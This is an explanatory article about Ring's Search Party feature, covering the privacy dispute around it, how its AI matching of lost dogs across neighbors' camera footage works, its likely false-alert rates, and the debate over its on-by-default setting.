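# Ring's Search Party: how it searches neighborhood camera footage for lost dogs

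## What Search Party is and how it came to the Super Bowl

Search Party is a feature of Ring, Amazon's brand of home security cameras, that helps people find lost dogs. The dog's owner posts a photo in the Ring app. Software then checks video from nearby outdoor Ring cameras for a similar-looking dog and alerts the owner of any camera that seems to have filmed the dog. The camera's owner decides whether to share the clip. Ring launched the feature in the United States in November 2025, with it on by default, and some people raised privacy concerns. Those concerns reached one of the year's largest television audiences when Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, on February 8, 2026.

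### Ring, its cameras and its message feed

Ring sells video doorbells and indoor and outdoor cameras that connect to an app on the owner's phone. Jamie Siminoff founded the company, Amazon bought it in 2018, and Siminoff returned to lead it in 2025 after a time away. Amazon gives his title as chief inventor. He revived police partnerships that Ring had scaled back in his absence, and acknowledged to GeekWire, a technology news site, that not everyone at the company supported this. Ring's dealings with the police were therefore already disputed when it introduced Search Party.

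Ring's doorbells are among the most popular security cameras in the US, and Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* describes them as the easiest for sharing video with neighbors and local police. Their popularity matters as much as the ease of sharing, because a house-to-house search only works where many houses have the same make of camera.

Search Party searches only saved video, according to Ring's product page, not the live picture that owners can watch in the app. Saved video consists of clips that a camera recorded earlier and that Ring stores on its servers for paying subscribers, so a camera without a subscription cannot take part. Press accounts have sometimes got this wrong. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* describes the software as scanning live feeds. Searching saved video is not obviously less intrusive,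 though, since an archive holds a record of who and what went past a house when nobody was watching.

Reports of lost dogs enter the system through Neighbors, Ring's free local message feed, which is available in the Ring app or as a separate app. Users enter a home address, and Neighbors notifies them when someone posts about crime or safety within a set radius of it. Users can shrink the radius, and those in rural areas can widen it. People can join without a Ring device. Ring does not display users' names, and local public safety agencies can see anything people post.

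Lost pets are among the most common subjects on the feed. Ring counted more than a million posts about lost or found pets in the year before it announced Search Party. (These are posts, not animals, though Tom's Guide's *Ring's new Search Party feature can help you find your lost dog* turned the figure into a million missing pets.)

For a post about a lost dog to work, neighbors have to read it, remember the dog and then go back through their own recordings, and many never read it. Smith (2025), in *Lost Dog?*, an article for the consumer technology site Techlicious, described turning Neighbors off because trivial posts about loud bangs drowned out the important ones. In Amazon's publicity, Chris, a camera owner in Florida, says that if you have not seen the post, "you're not checking your cameras every time something runs past the front". Search Party's software does the checking instead,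 and alerts the camera's owner about the dog only when it finds a possible match.

### From announcement to launch

Siminoff presented Search Party at Amazon's annual devices event in New York at the end of September 2025, alongside new doorbells, Echo speakers and Kindles. "We're turning individual concerns into community actions," he told the audience. In an interview with GeekWire that year, he credited recent advances in AI for the feature and said Ring could not have built it at a reasonable cost even two years earlier. Ring planned to start with dogs and add cats and other pets later. A year later, the switch in the app is labeled "Search for Lost Pets", but Ring's instructions still cover only dogs.

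Siminoff also emailed Ring's customers the week of the event. The Verge reported in *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default* that, according to the email, the service would reach outdoor cameras in November and customers could always turn it off. Ring was enabling the feature by default, so anyone who did not want to take part would have to turn it off. This had not been clear at the launch event. Smith's article, dated October 1, incorrectly describes the cameras as belonging to people "who have opted into the program".

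Ring appears to have kept to its schedule. Around the time of the Super Bowl, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote on X that Search Party had found 99 dogs in 90 days, a post quoted in PetaPixel's *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* (2026). Ninety days before the game was November 10, 2025. Jassy may have rounded the number of days, but the month is fairly certain.

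For the first three months, only people with a Ring camera could start a search. On February 2, 2026, Ring opened the service to anyone in the US who downloaded the free app. *Ring brings its ‘Search Party’ feature for finding lost dogs* (Perez, 2026) reported the change the same day. In its announcement, Amazon said Search Party had helped bring home more than one dog a day since launch, a claim it would soon repeat in the advertisement. It also promised $1 million to equip animal shelters with Ring cameras. Amazon said the US has more than 4,000 shelters, so an even split would give each less than $250, roughly the price of one of the doorbells Ring had shown in New York.

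The opening came six days before the game and gave Ring something to offer even viewers who owned none of its products. Ring's *How Search Party for Dogs Is Reuniting Pets with Their Owners* (2026), a blog post from the same day, already linked Search Party to the game through the story of Shadow, a dog who slips out past the guests at a party for "the Big Game". Instead of panicking, Shadow's owner opens the Ring app.

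### The advertisement

The 30-second spot features Siminoff himself and a missing dog called Milo. Milo's photo goes up in the Ring app, and Siminoff explains that one such post "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match". The view widens to a neighborhood map, where blue rings spread from the houses as one camera after another starts searching. Then a dog comes into a camera's view, and a box forms around it with the label "Milo Match". These quotations come from 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, a hostile account published in the days after the game. The advertisement also gives the figure of more than a dog a day.

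The 30-second ad left out most of the service's rules. As GeekWire pointed out, the alert goes to the camera's owner rather than the dog's, clips are shared only if the camera's owner chooses to share them, and a search expires after a few hours unless someone renews it. Viewers saw a single photo activate a whole neighborhood's cameras. The map contributed most to that impression, and Siminoff later regretted it.

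The reaction was quick, and much of it was hostile. Viewers called the spot "creepy" and "dystopian". One commenter on Jassy's post, which called Search Party a "compelling" use of AI, accused Amazon of passing off mass surveillance as dog rescue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said that the advertisement "previewed future surveillance of our streets". Senator Ed Markey, who had already written to Amazon about face recognition on Ring cameras, said that Ring was "turning your neighborhood into a surveillance network". Biometric Update's *Ring Super Bowl ad sparks backlash over AI camera surveillance* quotes both statements. Supporters replied that taking part was optional and that the feature only sped up what neighbors already do when they share posts about lost pets. Some owners returned their cameras. BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following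 Public Boycott* reports that several got refunds by arguing that Ring had changed its terms when it partnered with Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers used by the police. Ring called off the partnership four days after the game. The coverage quoted individual posts, not polls, so it is a poor guide to what the whole audience thought.

### Where the feature works now

Search Party is available only in the United States and, since October 2026, the United Kingdom. A search starts from a post in the Neighbors feed, so Ring couldn't launch the feature in Britain until Neighbors was available there. In April 2026 Ring still offered Neighbors only in the US and spoke of expanding it "in the near future". In June, Ring's help page for the feature, *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, listed only the US.

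Wilmot (2026), in *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*, reported on September 16 that Neighbors, spelled "Neighbours" in Britain, would come to the UK in October along with Search Party for Dogs. Eastern Eye's *Amazon’s Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups* (2026) gave the launch date as October 21 and presented the service as a rival to the local WhatsApp and Facebook groups that many British streets already have. Ring revised its help page at about that time, and the page now lists the UK as well.

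Two days before the launch, Fraser Sampson, formerly the UK government's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, asked in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (2026) whether community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

Search Party runs on all Ring doorbells and outdoor cameras, but not on indoor cameras. The Stick Up Cam and the Outdoor Cam qualify only if the owner has set the installation type to "Outdoor" in the app.

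Ring also uses the name Search Party for a settings menu where owners can turn the dog search and a second feature, Fire Watch, on or off separately. Fire Watch checks outdoor cameras for smoke and flames when Watch Duty, a nonprofit that monitors wildfires, reports a fire nearby. The dispute after the Super Bowl was about the dog search.

### The points in dispute

Ring and its critics disagree about four things: consent, benefit, searches for people, and access by police.

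Ring addresses consent by letting owners opt out. When GeekWire asked Siminoff how the company balanced the benefits of such features against privacy, he said, "You don't balance it." He said customers own their data and have complete control of it. Privacy advocates answer that many people never look at their settings, so a feature that is on by default includes cameras whose owners have made no decision about it.

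Amazon says Search Party reunites more than one dog a day with its owner. It cites owners such as Kylee in Wichita, Kansas, who found her dog Nyx within 15 minutes of seeing a neighbor's video. Amazon also says that millions of dogs go missing in the US every year, so these reunions account for a very small share of them.

But most of the alarm was about people. Ring says it did not design Search Party to process human biometrics, which are measurements of the body, such as the face, that can identify a person. Critics reply that software that can pick out one dog across a neighborhood could be adapted to pick out one person. Ring already offers Familiar Faces, a separate, optional feature that recognizes people whom a camera's owner has named. EFF's *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* argues that it is easy to imagine Ring combining the two features.

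Ring says it keeps Search Party footage out of Community Requests, a separate service that local police use to ask camera owners to volunteer video. It also denies giving federal immigration authorities access to its cameras. Civil liberties groups worry less about authorities getting footage directly from Ring than about what happens after an owner shares a clip with a local police department, which can keep it, combine it with other records or pass it on.

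## How a search runs, from a dog's photo to a shared clip

### The lost dog post

A search begins when someone posts about a lost dog in Neighbors, which anyone with a free account can do. When Lainey, a husky-shepherd mix, disappeared early one morning in Surprise, Arizona, her owner uploaded pictures and added a description, her last known location and his contact details, according to AARP, the American association for older people. Ring encourages owners to fill in a pet profile before a dog goes missing, so they already have a good photo ready.

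Posting alone creates an ordinary notice and does not start a search. The app offers Search Party as a further step, and a banner under the dog's photo shows when a search is running.

Ring allows a search only around the home of the dog's owner. In the FAQ on the feature's product page, *Be a hero in your neighborhood*, Ring presents this rule as a protection against misuse. Ring also says there that neighbors in the area can see every post behind a search, and that it moderates the feature and restricts access when it detects misuse. The home rule stops someone in Chicago from starting a search in Phoenix. It also seems to rule out a search for a dog that runs away from a campsite or from a sitter's house across town.

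The limit works only if the address is accurate, and Neighbors users enter their own. Ring does not explain in the FAQ how it checks the address or confirms that the dog belongs to the person posting. Someone could report a neighbor's dog as missing to find out where the neighbor walks it. Visible posts are probably the better safeguard, since the real owner or a friend might well recognize the photo. The poster also gets no clip unless someone with access to a camera sends it.

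### Which cameras take part

A camera takes part in a search only if it is an outdoor camera or doorbell, has Search Party turned on, and has saved video under a subscription. The account's owner can exclude individual cameras. People can start a search without paying Ring anything.

The dog also has to set off a recording. The saved clips are motion-triggered, as Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* explains, so a dog that passes on the far pavement without triggering the camera leaves no clip to search. Ring also sells round-the-clock recording for some cameras, but it doesn't say in the Search Party FAQ whether a search covers that footage.

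Ring's help page says that the cameras look for matches "in your recordings", and Fox News describes the material as "recent footage". Both descriptions suggest that the search covers clips saved before the owner posted, which would help because a dog may have been gone for an hour before anyone noticed. The software presumably also checks new clips as cameras save them, since a search runs for hours and the owner can extend it. Extending it would serve no purpose if the software only went through the saved clips once.

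### How software tells one dog from another

Search Party's software uses the dog's breed, size, fur pattern and markings, and the time and place of its escape, according to *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, an article by the journalist David Pogue, who had interviewed Siminoff. Time and place can rule out many clips, since a dog that escaped at noon can't be the one in a clip from ten that morning. Size is harder to use, because a small dog near a doorbell can fill as much of the picture as a large one by the curb.

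Ring has not published its method, but it is very likely similar to most published methods for recognizing individual animals. These find the animal in the picture, turn its image into a list of numbers, measure how similar that list is to one from another image, and accept the pair as a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

The first step is to find the animal in the image. A network that learns from whole photos may learn the sofa along with the dog, and then fail to recognize the same dog on a lawn. De Marsico, Jain and Miglino (2026) point out this risk in *Beyond Humans*, their study of animal faces. The usual remedy is to run a detector that draws a box around the animal, and discard everything outside it. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tried this with a standard detector in *From Visual to Multimodal*, a study of matching lost pets. Cropping raised how often their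 system ranked the right cat first from 81% to 84%, but lowered the figure for dogs from 44% to 38%. It may have hurt the dog results because those photos were already close-ups of faces. A doorbell clip shows a small dog in a wide view of lawn and street, so a search could hardly do without this step.

A neural network then converts the cropped image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One network that De Marsico and colleagues tested produces 512 numbers per photo. Information about a trait such as breed or a white paw is usually spread across the whole list. Ring's software may therefore respond to the traits on Pogue's list without measuring each one separately.

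The network has to learn to give two photos of one dog similar lists, and photos of two dogs different ones. Both studies train it on sets of three photos: two of the same animal and one of another. Write d(same) for the distance between the lists for the matching pair and d(other) for the distance between one of those photos and the third. Kudryavtsev and colleagues then compute a penalty:

penalty = max(0, d(same)² − d(other)² + 0.45)

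The penalty reaches zero only when the other animal is farther away than the matching photo by at least a set margin, here 0.45 in squared distance. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty over a very large number of such sets. The network learns most from the hardest sets, such as those with two different golden retrievers in the same pose. It learns to compare dogs in general, so it can handle a dog that was never in its training photos. A lost-dog search depends on this because the missing dog is nearly always new to the software.

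Comparing two lists is simple arithmetic. *ApexID* (2026), a system for recognizing individuals of many species, scales every list to the same length and ranks stored images by their similarity to the new one. A common measure is to multiply the lists number by number and add up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the lost dog's photo gave (0.6, 0.8). If a dog on one camera gave (0.8, 0.6), the similarity would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. If a dog on another camera gave (1, 0), the similarity would be 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first camera's owner would get an alert.

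The result then depends on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more real sightings, including blurred and distant ones, but also lets through more other dogs. No threshold can prevent both missed sightings and false matches when some photos of different dogs look more alike than some photos of the same dog, which is common among dogs of the same breed.

### Where the analysis happens

Most of the evidence suggests that the analysis runs on Ring's servers. Ring says "your cameras use AI" to spot missing dogs, and Amazon also writes of cameras that look for dogs. Taken literally, those descriptions would mean that the analysis runs inside the camera.

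The Verge's *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default* states most plainly that Ring analyzes the footage in its cloud, as it does for alerts about people, vehicles and packages. The article's writer had interviewed Siminoff that week. Popular Science also describes Ring analyzing clips in cloud storage. The requirement for saved video fits this account but doesn't prove it, because Ring would still need a saved clip to show the owner even if the camera did its own matching.

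Ring has the technology for this kind of search and uses it in Video Search, a separate feature that lets owners search their own recordings by typing a phrase such as "dog in my backyard". *Ring’s Billion-Scale Semantic Video Search with Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL and pgvector*, a post from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes how it works. Ring's servers take frames from each saved video at regular intervals and turn each frame into a list of 768 numbers. They turn the typed phrase into a list too, then find the frames with the most similar lists, measuring similarity with the same multiplication and addition as in the example above. Ring adds about two billion lists a day and stores between 100 and 200 billion.

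Video Search works within one customer's recordings, and Ring keeps each customer's lists separate, but Search Party would need to compare one photo with the recordings of many customers. It would also have to tell one dog from another, which is much harder than telling a dog from a package. Video Search relies on CLIP, a general model that links images and text. Even a CLIP model that Kudryavtsev and colleagues trained on pets ranked the right dog first only 44% of the time, compared with 75% for the largest image model they tried.

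A camera could in principle do the matching itself. *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025) describes a system for small, low-power devices that stores the lists for known animals on the device and compares new sightings with them. Its test data included dogs. Ring says it has optimized Search Party to have "minimal impact" on a camera's performance and battery life, which is consistent with the camera doing some of the processing. But Ring has published nothing that describes the whole search as running on the camera, and "your cameras use AI" is best read as meaning that Ring runs AI software on the cameras' video.

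Where the analysis happens matters for Ring's claim that owners stay in control. Siminoff told Pogue that Ring is "not doing this collectively across everything", and each owner does decide separately whether to share. But if the analysis happens in the cloud, Ring's computers have already examined the clips before an owner makes that decision.

### How often the matching goes wrong

Published accuracy figures for identifying dogs have improved quickly. De Marsico and colleagues adapted a general image-recognition network to dog faces and tested it on 93 dogs that were not in its training data. When judging whether two photos showed the same dog, the network was right 96.8% of the time. When comparing a photo with one stored picture of each dog, it ranked the right dog first 84% of the time and in the top five 97% of the time. The best earlier method on this collection scored about 40% and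 69%.

Kudryavtsev and colleagues trained their models on far more data, 1.9 million photos of about 695,000 animals, and tested them on a larger set of dogs. Their best system, which combined each photo with a written description, ranked the right dog first 78% of the time, about three percentage points more often than with the photo alone. Descriptions might also help Search Party, since owners write them when they post about a lost dog. But an AI model wrote the study's descriptions in a uniform style, and the researchers have not yet tested descriptions written by owners.

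A real search would probably do worse than both sets of figures suggest. The dog photos came from the internet and were mostly sharp pictures of faces, whereas a doorbell may record the side of a dog, from above, at night, for two seconds. De Marsico and colleagues also tested primates, using blurrier photos that were often taken from a distance. With the threshold set to accept 1% of false pairs, their best models accepted 82% of the genuine pairs for lemurs, 71% for golden monkeys and 63% for chimpanzees. These are different animals, and the researchers had less material to train on, but the results may be a better guide to doorbell footage than those for dog portraits.

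The ranking test has another drawback as a guide to real searches. The system has to pick which of 93 dogs is in a picture, and the right dog is always among them. In a real search, nearly every dog on camera is some other dog, and the lost one may not have passed any camera at all. Nobody sees a ranked list, either. Each alert goes to a different household, whose members see only their own clip and can't know that a better match turned up three streets away. Ring could rank the candidates centrally before it sends any alerts, but it hasn't said that it does. The useful measure is therefore how often a single comparison goes wrong.

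A made-up example shows how much that matters. Suppose the cameras in a search hold 3,000 clips of other dogs, ten from each of 300 cameras, and three clips of the missing dog. Suppose also that the software wrongly matches 1% of the clips of other dogs and recognizes the missing dog in 80% of its clips. That gives 3,000 × 0.01 = 30 false alerts and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 true ones on average. Only about one alert in thirteen is right, because clips of other dogs outnumber clips of the missing dog a thousand to one.

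The table repeats the calculation with other error rates. Two rows use results for dogs from Kudryavtsev and colleagues, at the threshold where a system is as likely to accept a wrong pair as to reject a right one. The error rate at that threshold was 3.14% for their best system and 15.08% for MiewID, a model that other researchers had trained on wildlife and the study used without retraining.

| Case | Other dogs wrongly matched | Right dog recognized | False alerts | True alerts |
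|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 80% | 30 | 2.4 |
| Stricter threshold (made up) | 0.1% | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Best system in Kudryavtsev and colleagues | 3.14% | 96.86% | 94 | 2.9 |
| MiewID on the same dogs | 15.08% | 84.92% | 452 | 2.5 |

The stricter threshold produces three false alerts instead of 30, but it is more likely to miss the dog, which matters most when the dog passes few cameras. If only one camera films the dog and the system recognizes it half the time, the search fails half the time. With three clips and an 80% chance of recognizing the dog in each, the chance of missing it in all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1%. That assumes the misses are independent, which they often wouldn't be, because neighboring houses are dark at the same time.

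The rate of false alerts also varies from dog to dog, which an average doesn't show. The owner of a black Labrador in a suburb full of black Labradors can expect many more false alerts than the owner of the only dalmatian in the area. False alerts would also cluster at certain cameras, because a lookalike that lives on the street passes the same ones regularly.

A person therefore has to check each match, and Ring has built the feature that way. Checking takes little effort, since thirty false alerts over 300 cameras come to one for every ten cameras, and most people can dismiss a wrong dog at a glance. But the camera's owner has probably never met the missing dog and has only a photo to go by, so the dog's owner makes the final decision. De Marsico and colleagues assume much the same arrangement for lost pets, with software narrowing down the candidates and the owner making the final identification.

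### The alert and the choice

The alert reads "Your camera may have spotted a missing dog!" and shows the photo from the post beside the clip from the recipient's camera. Ring also sends it to shared users, such as a partner or housemate to whom the account's owner has given access to the camera. Only the owner can change the Search Party settings, but shared users can also send the clip, so Ring's usual phrase, that you choose what to share, is slightly too simple for these households.

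Whoever gets the alert can send the clip, call the dog's owner, send a message, or do nothing. They can also mute the alerts. If they do nothing, nothing is shared, and the owner never learns about the match. This protects the neighbor but weakens the search. Lainey, for example, got out in the small hours, when an alert would have reached people who were asleep.

A shared clip appears as a comment on the lost dog post, according to Ring's FAQ, and neighbors in the area can see the post. That is more public than Amazon's description of sharing information "with the neighbor searching for their pet" may suggest. One tap shares both the footage and the location. The Neighbors app does not show users' names, but a clip from a front door with a location attached gives people nearby a good idea of whose door it is.

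The clip may show people as well as a dog. In Ring's account of Nyx, the dog from Wichita, a neighbor commented that someone had recently appeared on their camera with a dog matching Nyx's description. That person may only have been helping a stray, and had no say in what the neighbor did with the video. A camera owner who would rather not post such a clip can call or message instead to say where and when the dog passed, which is usually all the dog's owner needs.

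### How a search ends

A search stops after a few hours unless the dog's owner confirms that the dog is still missing. If the search stops, the owner can start another. Owners can also update the post to tell neighbors that the dog is home.

The time limit keeps forgotten searches from running for weeks after the dog is home. But owners have to renew a search to keep it going, sometimes while they are out looking for the dog. Amazon reminds them to do so. Truffle, a Labrador in Bakersfield, California, was missing for about a day and a half, and his owner would have had to renew a search several times to cover that period.

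### What Ring has not disclosed

Ring has not disclosed how large an area a search covers, how far back in the saved video it goes, how similar two dogs must be to trigger an alert, or how often the alerts are wrong. It also hasn't said exactly how long "a few hours" is.

Ring describes the area of a dog search only as "nearby" or "around a pet owner's home". It gives more detail about Fire Watch, where its partner Watch Duty sends the fire's location, Ring sets a search area from it, and only cameras inside that area start searching. The size of the area would matter a lot to dog owners. Lainey was found about a mile and a half from home, so a search with a half-mile radius would have missed her there, though it might have spotted her on the way.

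Widening the search produces more false alerts. Area grows with the square of the radius, so going from half a mile to a mile and a half covers nine times the area and, where houses are evenly spread, about nine times the cameras. In the earlier example, the 3,000 clips would become 27,000, and the 30 false alerts would become 270. Ring would have to accept the extra false alerts or raise the threshold and miss more real sightings.

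Looking further back has a similar effect, since every extra hour of saved video adds more dogs. The natural starting point is the time of the escape, which is on Pogue's list of what the software studies. Owners often don't know it exactly. Whether Ring then goes back an hour or a day affects both the chance of finding the dog and the amount of other people's video that the software examines. (Ring's new default encryption may come to limit this too.)

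The threshold and the error rates mean little without each other. A similarity score of 0.9, for example, might be strict in one system and lax in another. To judge Search Party, an outsider would need to know how many alerts Ring sends, how many of them show the right dog, and how many missing dogs passed a participating camera without an alert. Ring could easily count the alerts and estimate how many were right from the clips people share, though an ignored alert might mean either a wrong dog or a busy neighbor. The misses are harder to count because usually no one finds out about them. Ring warns on its help page that Fire Watch can report a fire where there is none and miss a real one. The dog section of the same page has no such warning and says only that the alert shows what "might be the lost dog".

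## The default-on setting and how owners opt out

Ring assumes that camera owners consent to having their saved video searched unless they opt out in the app. It asks for permission each time before sharing a clip, and shares nothing if the owner doesn't respond.

### Why people call it both opt-in and opt-out

Search Party has been called both "opt-in", which fits the sharing of footage, and "opt-out", which fits the search. In February 2026, Android Authority, a news site about phones and gadgets, wrote that Ring had designed an "opt-in approach" to balance privacy with helping a neighbor. It had just explained that the camera's owner decides whether to share the footage, so "opt-in" there describes the sharing. A later Android Authority article said that Ring enables the feature by default and that users can opt out, which describes the search. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart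 home products for The Verge, added to the confusion in *Ring’s new Search Party feature is on by default* by writing of "getting opted in by default", meaning that Ring had opted her in.

Consumer Reports distinguishes scanning from sharing more clearly than most sources do. It says Search Party scans video from every available camera nearby "without asking your permission each time", but that the app asks before sharing anything.

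Confusing consent to the search with consent to sharing footage tends to help Ring, because its assurances are mostly about sharing. "We don't want data escaping people's environment without them knowing," Siminoff told Tuohy. That assurance holds only if a customer's "environment" includes Ring's cloud, where the search most likely runs. T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs* confuses the two when it reports that some users felt Ring would add the feature "whether they liked it or not", and then reassures them that Ring will ask before sharing footage. That is a good answer for someone worried about sharing, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't want the search at all.

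### How to turn the search off

The current steps are:

1. Open the Ring app and tap the menu, the three lines at the top left.
2. Tap Control Center.
3. Tap Search Party.
4. Set "Search for Lost Pets" to Disable.

To exclude only some cameras, an owner can tap the blue pet icon next to "Search for Lost Pets" and choose which ones to leave out. Someone might keep the street-facing doorbell in the search, for example, but exclude the back garden camera. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* tells readers to repeat the process for every camera, but Consumer Reports says owners can turn the setting off for the whole account at once. Ring doesn't explain what happens when an owner adds a camera later, so owners may want to check the setting again after installing one.

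Ring's version of the opt-out instructions has six steps, the last of which is for Fire Watch. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained of a six-step process in his letter about the advertisement and also called the arrangement "only passive consent", according to his office. The steps are easy enough for someone who knows the setting exists, but finding out about it is harder. On its help page about the contents of Control Center, Ring doesn't list Search Party, though it says that another feature, Amazon Sidewalk, "is turned on by default". In its Search Party FAQ, Ring says that owners can turn the feature off "at any time" and choose cameras "to opt out". A careful reader can infer that the feature starts on, but Ring doesn't say so there.

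Shared users can't change the Search Party settings. A housemate with shared access can post the doorbell's video to the neighborhood feed, but has to ask the account's owner to take the camera out of Search Party.

Several other settings look as if they might do the same job:

- **Muting the alerts.** Ring offers this in the FAQ as a way to avoid the notices, and says nothing there about it stopping the search. Turning off "Search for Lost Pets" does stop it: Popular Science says that Ring then no longer uses the owner's clips to look for pets and sends no notices about them. Muting probably gives the worst of both. The software still goes through the video, but the owner doesn't see the match and so is unlikely to help anyone find a dog.
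- **Turning off Neighbors.** This has its own switch in Control Center. Consumer Reports says it stops the owner from creating posts and from receiving them from neighbors and the police. Search Party has a separate switch, so people who left the feed years ago because of the noise shouldn't assume that their cameras left with them.
- **Saving less video.** Engadget suggests deleting all saved clips as a further step. Ring keeps a subscriber's videos for 180 days by default, and the owner can cut that to as little as one day. Either measure leaves a search less to look through, but it also throws away the recordings that the owner is paying for, and the camera goes on saving new ones.

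End-to-end encryption should also keep a camera out, since Ring can't read the video, but it disables much else besides.

### The second switch: Fire Watch

A switch for "Natural Hazards (Fire Watch)" is below "Search for Lost Pets". Consumer Reports says it is also on by default, and that owners can use its blue flame icon to choose individual cameras. Popular Science notes that the menu shows only the options available in the owner's area, so some people may see just one switch.

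Fire Watch starts when Watch Duty, the wildfire nonprofit, reports a fire near the owner's location. According to Ring, the owner gets a phone notice, and the outdoor cameras begin checking for flames and smoke and alert the owner if they detect any. The checking requires a subscription, but owners without one still get the fire notices and can watch live video. Fire Watch ends when Watch Duty reports that the fire is fully contained or no longer a threat.

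Owners with a suitable subscription can also send Watch Duty an ongoing series of still images for firefighters and the public. Each image comes with the camera's location, the time it was taken and any signs of fire the software detected, and Watch Duty may put the images on its public map. Ring asks for permission again for each fire. Sharing ends after 24 hours unless the owner extends it. Owners get a reminder an hour before it ends and can stop sharing sooner. Ring warns that images already made public may stay in circulation.

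Like the dog search, Fire Watch checks footage by default but asks owners before sharing it. An owner who agrees to share with Fire Watch may provide up to a day of pictures from a known address, compared with a single clip for the dog search. The default checking is easier to defend for fires, because a camera that spots smoke may save its owner's house. An owner could reasonably object to the dog search and still want Fire Watch, and each has its own switch. Engadget's instructions turn off both. Ring doesn't make clear whether turning off Fire Watch stops only the cameras' checking or also the notices about nearby fires, which matters to owners in wildfire areas.

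### What opting out leaves unchanged

The switch covers only the owner's cameras. If a neighbor across the road has a Ring doorbell with a view of your front path, its clips of you and your dog can still be searched, whatever settings you choose in your own app.

People without a Ring account have no setting to switch off. Tuohy (2026) pointed out in a later Verge article, *After Search Party backlash, Ring is still avoiding the bigger questions*, that the camera's owner chooses whether to share footage while the people in it may have no choice. Krishnamoorthi similarly complained that neighbors have "limited at best awareness" of the scanning. As the dog search works now, the people most exposed are those walking a dog that resembles a missing one, because a false match can put a clip of them on the neighborhood feed.

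Owners who opt out also appear to keep the right to use the service. Ring doesn't list taking part as a condition for starting a search, so someone can withhold their own video and still have their neighbors' cameras searched when their dog gets out. This is generous to dog owners, but it means Ring can't rely on self-interest to recruit cameras, which is one reason it might want the feature on by default.

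### The case for the default

The main argument for the default is that a search needs a lot of cameras. Suppose that a lost dog walks past some number of eligible Ring cameras, and that a given share of their owners take part. If the owners decide independently of one another, the chance that the dog passes at least one participating camera is

1 − (1 − share taking part)^(number of cameras passed)

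| Share of owners taking part | Dog passes 1 camera | Dog passes 5 cameras | Dog passes 10 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

These are upper limits on success, since the software can miss the dog and the camera's owner can ignore the alert. They show that participation matters most where Ring cameras are sparse. On a street where every third house has a Ring doorbell, a search would be nearly as likely to succeed with half the owners participating as with nine-tenths. In a village with one doorbell on the road out, the search depends on whether that one owner participates.

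The same calculation applies to a person on foot. If half the owners have opted out, someone who walks past ten eligible cameras has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing only cameras that are opted out. An owner who opts out does little for the privacy of people on the street unless most of the neighbors do the same.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants, comparing people who would get an option unless they refused it with people who had to choose it. On average, the default moved choices toward the option by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion turns this into odds about 3.4 times as high. If 20% of people would switch a feature on themselves, about 46% would have it when it starts on, and 50% would become about 77%.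 By the table's calculation, going from 20% to 46% raises the chance that a dog passing five cameras passes at least one with the feature on from 67% to about 95%.

Results varied widely around the average. Several of the studies found no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Defaults had larger effects in consumer settings and smaller ones in environmental settings. Their effects were also larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Search Party meets all the conditions for a larger effect, since it is a setting on a consumer product, Ring recommends it warmly, and it was already on when owners first heard of it. Its effect may well be larger than average also because a Ring owner has to go three menus deep to see the choice, whereas many experiments on defaults put it right in front of people. No one has published a test of Search Party itself,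 so the size of the effect is a guess, though there is little doubt about its direction.

Ring can also say that it gave notice. Siminoff's email went out more than a month before the launch, and the switch was already in the app. Tuohy checked that week and found it on for all her cameras. An owner who read the email closely could have opted out before the first search ran. But the line "You can always turn off Search Party" left people to infer the default. T3 says it led users to speculate that the feature would turn on automatically. The email also can't have done much to inform anyone who bought a camera later.

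Another argument for the default is that the search puts almost no burden on the owner. Ring's software already examines clips for other alerts, such as package alerts, and nothing leaves the account unless the owner taps to share it. Most people would probably agree to help find a neighbor's dog on those terms, and on this view the default just saves them the trouble of turning the feature on.

Amazon had used the same approach before with Sidewalk, which Ring's Control Center page does describe as on by default. Sidewalk uses some Ring cameras and Echo speakers, along with a little of each owner's internet connection, to form a shared wireless network. Consumer Reports mentions that this network could help find a lost pet wearing a tracker. Like Search Party, Sidewalk is of little use if few people join, and it gives each owner little reason to look for the setting to turn it on.

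### The case for asking first

Tuohy agrees with nearly all of this, which makes her objection awkward for Ring. She called Search Party "a great use of AI", accepted that the default would make it much more effective, and said she would keep it on at her own house, where she already uses her cameras to find her pets. She still thought Ring should have asked. "This is more about consent than privacy," she wrote. She saw little technical difference between Search Party and the package alerts she already had, but she had never told Ring to look for dogs, as she had for packages.

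Her complaint is about who decides what Ring may do with her video, so more reunions or an easier way to opt out wouldn't resolve it. Ring might reply that software companies add features all the time and can't ask about each one. That argument is somewhat persuasive for features that serve the owner, such as an alert about the owner's own package. But a dog search uses the owner's recordings to help someone else find a dog. It doesn't seem excessive for Ring to ask once before searching those recordings.

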